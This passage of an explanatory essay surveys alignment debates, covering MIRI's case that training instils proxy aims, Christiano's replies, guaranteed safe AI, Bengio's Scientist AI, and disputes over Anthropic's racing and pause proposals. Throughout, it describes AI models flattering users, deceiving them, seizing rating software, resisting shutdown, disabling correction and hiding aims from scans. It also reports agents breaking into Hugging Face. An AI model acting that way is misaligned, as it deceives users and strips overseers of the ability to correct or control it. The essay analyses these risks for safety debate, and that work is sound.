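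DeepMind's team adds that people should consider what they are unusually good at. Someone who already knows how to fit a probe and catch its mistakes may do the most good by building monitors for reasoning that models don't write out. A security engineer who would need two years of retraining to do that work should probably stay in security, especially if powerful AI could arrive before the retraining ends.

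## Objections to relying on present training methods

Someone can accept that scaled-up transformers may become AGI, and even that researchers will learn to understand them fairly well, and still think that nobody should build AGI this way. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) are the best-known defenders of this view. MIRI, one of the first organisations to work on alignment, no longer expects anyone to solve the problem in time and argues for an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI.

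### Why MIRI expects the wrong aims

Training adjusts a model's weights based on its outputs. According to *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, this tends to strengthen whatever mechanism most easily produces better-scoring behaviour, which may not be the one the programmer wanted. For instance, developers wanted chatbots to help people, but training often rewarded flattery, and some chatbots became sycophantic.

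Retraining a chatbot to stop flattering its users may not change the aim that led it to flatter them. Suppose a model has learned to seek its users' approval. While it is weak, it gets the most approval by working hard and paying a few compliments. Its developers penalise the compliments, and the problem seems to be gone. A far more capable version with the same aim could also get approval by deceiving users about its work, or by taking over the software that records their ratings, and the penalty on compliments wouldn't prevent either.

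Yudkowsky's main precedent is evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants, yet few people want as many descendants as possible. They want things like sex and sweet food, which used to lead to more descendants. Contraceptives and artificial sweeteners now let them have these things without that result.

He also expects abilities to carry over to new situations more reliably than good aims. If a model has a false belief about chemistry, its experiments will fail, which gives it a reason to change the belief. A bad aim gets no such correction, because achieving it counts as success by the model's own standard.

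Developers could settle for a model that lets people correct it, whatever its other aims. Yudkowsky thinks this is very hard to train, because a model is less likely to achieve almost any aim if it lets people change that aim. He compares such a model to a superintelligence that believes 51 is prime but has no other faults. Since 51 is 3 × 17, the belief conflicts with the rest of arithmetic, and the better the system reasons, the harder the belief is to preserve. Such a mind may be possible, but he doesn't expect training on labelled examples to produce it.

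In *AGI Ruin*, an essay on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky wrote that people could solve the problems of alignment if they had 100 years and unlimited retries. His example of how slowly simple ideas arrive is the rule of setting negative numbers to zero inside a neural network. It works much better than an S-shaped curve, but most networks used the curve for decades before the field adopted the rule. With alignment, people get retries only while a failed system is too weak to stop them. A method with a 50% chance of working each time has a 99.9% chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts, but only a 50% chance if the first attempt has to work.

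Researchers may have little time to practise on systems close to human level. MIRI expects weak AIs to have a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills, and strong ones to be well outside the human range.

### Finding a bad aim without being able to remove it

Suppose a scan finds that a model is trying to avoid being shut down. Unlike Claude Opus 4.6's Russian replies, this aim may have no identifiable cause that developers can fix. They would probably train the model further until the scan no longer detected the aim, but that might only hide it. If the extra training removes the aim 70% of the time, hides it 20% and leaves it detectable 10%, then there is still a 22% chance (0.2 / 0.9) that the aim is there when the scan finds nothing.

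The company could refuse to use the model. Yudkowsky answers in *AGI Ruin* that a less careful rival would then build something similar a couple of years later. On this view, the best use of interpretability is to produce evidence that persuades everyone to stop building such models. That is still a substantial use, and researchers don't need to know how to fix the problems they find.

### Christiano's replies

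Christiano argued in 2016 that nobody should be confident that aligning prosaic AGI is impossible. To prove it impossible, someone would have to rule out every method anyone might try, which he compared to proving that nobody can break into a particular computer system. He knew of no argument that came close to doing this.

His reply works well against a claim of impossibility but less well against *AGI Ruin*, which only predicts that people won't find a solution in time. That forecast doesn't have to rule out every method, but it depends on an estimate of how fast a young field will move, and most forecasts about AI have been poor.

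Christiano also thought that strong evidence that prosaic alignment is infeasible would be extremely valuable. People would know that they couldn't build AGI first and catch up on alignment afterwards, so they would have to coordinate to avoid building it. Work on prosaic alignment is therefore useful even if it fails, as long as researchers learn why.

When a model makes mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, developers can retrain it on those inputs and repeat the process as new mistakes appear. In a technical exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano agreed that this fails if one of the mistakes is to disable the correction process. For example, if a model makes 100 errors in a million decisions, and each error has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disabling the correction process, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of them does.

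Christiano hopes that developers can train a model to leave a very wide margin around anything irreversible. A model that manages a data centre could be fairly bad at scheduling jobs, as long as it never went near the logs or the off switch. This is much easier to specify than perfect behaviour. But developers would also have to identify models that would fail catastrophically in some rare situation, without letting the catastrophe happen. They would need simulations that the model couldn't distinguish from real use, or some way of reading its internals, so Christiano's reply depends partly on the tools that MIRI doubts will be enough.

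Another reply is that evolution is a misleading precedent. Evolution acts on genes and never edits a person's brain directly, whereas developers adjust the network itself and choose what it learns from. Dog breeding may be a closer comparison, because breeders selected for temperament and mostly got loyal animals. But dogs are less intelligent than their breeders, so their loyalty doesn't show that similar methods would work on an AI more intelligent than its developers.

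Amodei has objected that the pessimistic argument assumes an AI will single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. The argument's defenders reply that they have argued for this conclusion at length. In a discussion with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo gave a different reason for hope. He agreed that humans would find it very difficult to align arbitrarily capable AI, but he expected AIs to be doing most of the alignment work by then. That helps only if AI becomes good at alignment research before it becomes too dangerous to trust with that research.

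Much of this depends on whether training produces unpredictable aims whatever the data, or whether people just don't yet know which data would produce the aims they want. Researchers could investigate this by training the same small model 100 times from different random weights, then comparing how the copies behave in situations far from their training. If the copies mostly behaved alike, training would look less chaotic, though they could all behave in the same wrong way.

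Researchers can also partly test whether fixes survive increases in capability. A company could apply the procedure that removed a planted aim from one model, unchanged, to each of its next three models. A rising failure rate would support MIRI's position, and a falling one would support Christiano's. But a falling rate would not fully answer Yudkowsky, who thinks that some problems appear only in systems that are already dangerous. His view is a warning, but it is also a weakness in his position, because no experiment on a safe system could refute it.

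### Designs meant to be safe from the start

If present training methods give developers too little control over a model's aims, researchers could work on other designs. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a family of designs called guaranteed safe AI. Each has a mathematical model of the world, a precise statement of which outcomes must not happen, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI's actions will avoid those outcomes in that model.

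An insulin pump shows how this might work. The world model describes how insulin and food change a patient's blood sugar, and the safety statement is that blood sugar never falls below a certain level. The verifier approves a controller only if it comes with a proof that no sequence of doses the controller could choose would break this rule. But if the world model doesn't include alcohol, which can lower blood sugar, a patient who drinks a lot of it may be in danger even though the proof is correct.

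AI's progress in mathematics makes the proofs much easier to obtain. It helps less with the other two parts, because nobody has a precise model of human society or a complete statement of what counts as harming it. The approach therefore looks much more promising for pumps, power grids and software than for a general assistant.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, has proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals. It would generate theories that might explain the evidence, weigh them by probability, and state how uncertain its answers are. Ordinary pretraining teaches a model to continue what people write, including their lies. A Scientist AI would instead treat "the mayor wrote that the bridge is safe" as a fact about the mayor and separately estimate whether the bridge is safe.

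Bengio also wants to use the Scientist AI as a guardrail for ordinary agents. It would estimate the chance that each proposed action would cause harm and block the action if that chance was too high. The limit would have to be very low. If it were 1 in 100,000, ten million approved actions could still cause up to 100 harms on average. The guardrail could also miss a harmful plan made up of many steps that each look innocent.

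Someone could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action is most likely to make money and then taking that action. Even a system without aims can affect what it predicts, as when a forecast of a bank run makes customers withdraw their savings. Bengio's proposal reduces the danger of an AI having unwanted aims of its own, but people would still have to control how others use the AI.

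MIRI's earlier research addressed more basic questions about what an agent is and why one would ever accept correction. In 2015, Soares and colleagues examined a way of making an agent indifferent to whether people press its off switch, and found that the agent would have no reason to keep the switch working. Results like this can expose a bad idea before anyone builds it, but the research hasn't yet produced a buildable alternative.

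The usual reply to all these proposals is that they won't keep up with scaled transformers. If a safer design needed three times as much computation for the same ability, and training computation kept growing fourfold a year, the safer design would be about ten months behind with equal funding and about four years behind with a hundredth of the funding. Most of the four-year gap comes from the budget, which governments or companies could change. Nobody knows the actual efficiency penalty, and the best way to find out would be to train a Scientist AI and an ordinary model with the same computation and compare them on the same research problems.

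New designs and prosaic methods can also overlap. A Scientist AI could be a transformer with a different training objective. Researchers would still want to examine its internals to check that it was estimating what is true and hadn't acquired aims during training.

### Whether safety researchers need frontier models

Anthropic's founders wanted to reduce the risks of AI by building it themselves. Amodei argues for working with the most advanced models partly because weaker ones lack some of the behavior that alignment researchers need to study. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that slowing down to study alignment in 2023 would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, because models couldn't yet act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant extent.

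This objection is partly right. Evaluation awareness became a serious problem for testers only once models could notice tests. But biologists learned from bacteria how cells switch genes on and off, and interpretability researchers developed many of their methods on small models before using them on large ones.

Researchers who need an advanced model don't necessarily have to work for a company that builds one. METR has studied Anthropic's internal data from outside, and Amodei wants every frontier company to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. That access isn't yet standard, and the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had to work without it. A company could test whether outsiders are at a disadvantage by giving an internal team and an embedded outside team the same model with a planted flaw and seeing which finds it.

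Amodei also argues that a careful company can influence others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "race to the top", in which such a company publishes safety methods that others can use and puts pressure on them to match its practices. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times.

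Outside evidence for this is mixed. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, Anthropic came first with a C+ in the 2026 AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Anthropic led in five of the six categories, so its rivals had not caught up. In July, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the industry was moving in the wrong direction on safety. Neither source shows what the other companies would have done without Anthropic, and they might have done worse.

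### The charge of feeding the race

The Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet [racing] to build it first", and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. Constantin (2026) reports the organisers' more specific charges in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, including that Anthropic presents self-improvement to investors as a core advantage and that it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February. The Future of Life Institute, whose index had ranked Anthropic first, also published a condemnation on 18 November.

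The signatories include Soares, Connor Leahy and Geoffrey Irving, who co-invented debate as an AI safety method, as well as Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI developed as fast as possible. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The breadth of the list is good evidence that many people distrust Anthropic, but it does little to support any one account of the danger, because someone who dislikes regulation and someone who wants AI development halted can both object to "self-serving regulation".

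Amodei accepts part of the main charge. He writes that leading gives a company more influence over its rivals but also accelerates the field, and that Anthropic has made many mistakes in balancing the two. The dispute is then about two quantities. Let s be the share of the risk that Anthropic's example and research remove, and a the proportion by which the faster race increases whatever risk is left:

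risk with Anthropic / risk without it = (1 − s)(1 + a)

If s is 25%, Anthropic does more good than harm only if a is below 33%. Nobody has measured either number. The best evidence would be internal documents from Anthropic's competitors, which could show how often a company released something earlier because of Claude and how often it added a safeguard because Anthropic had one.

People inside the companies disagree too. Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September and said the two were more focused on beating each other and foreign competitors than on safety (Fortune, 2026). This is one person's judgement, though Coxon had first-hand knowledge of both companies.

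### Proposals to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for the industry to slow down because AI was helping to build its successors much faster than before and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6–12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

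In 2016, Christiano guessed that AI researchers would probably need very strong evidence that alignment was infeasible before they seriously discussed coordination. An accident and a faster pace of research turned out to be enough to start those discussions, but haven't yet led to binding limits.

In November, Amodei outlined legislation that would let the US government block the training or release of a dangerous model and impose a waiting period before a much more capable model could help improve future ones. Anthropic adopted its own 14-day wait, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for the law. If a company finishes a new frontier model every six months, a 14-day wait leaves the newest model available for such research 92% of the time, and a 90-day wait about half the time. Older models could still help during the wait, so even 90 days would slow progress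 by less than half.

Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei called the delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, so investors don't seem to have considered the announcement a serious sacrifice, although share prices move for many reasons. According to Parekh, Amodei describes the voluntary steps as experiments. Critics who remember the dropped commitments have reason to want something firmer.

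Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the company that is winning the race set its pace. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Amodei now says nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, since a single company that defects could endanger the public. That leaves the question of who writes the law. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026), Anthropic had already secretly circulated draft legislation to lawmakers, and after it leaked, the chief strategy officer of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for regulation, asked why anyone should trust the company. A uniform limit on the pace of development could also benefit whichever company is ahead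 by making it harder to overtake. This doesn't make the limit a bad idea, but it is a good reason to let people outside the industry set it.

MIRI wants development to stop, while Amodei considers stopping both infeasible and undesirable. Feasibility depends largely on whether governments can detect violations. The largest data centres are hard to hide, but algorithms could keep improving during a halt, reducing the computation needed for a given capability. If that requirement kept falling at the recent rate of a factor of three each year, governments would have to lower any limit on computation to a ninth of its original level after two years to hold capabilities constant. Governments could test detection now by agreeing to declare their large data centres and checking whether inspectors can find one that a participant has deliberately left off the list.

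Whether a halt is desirable depends heavily on how hard alignment is. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The promise would be worth more if the company said in advance what evidence would convince it. For example, researchers might plant a goal in three successive models and find that no known method removes it from any of them.
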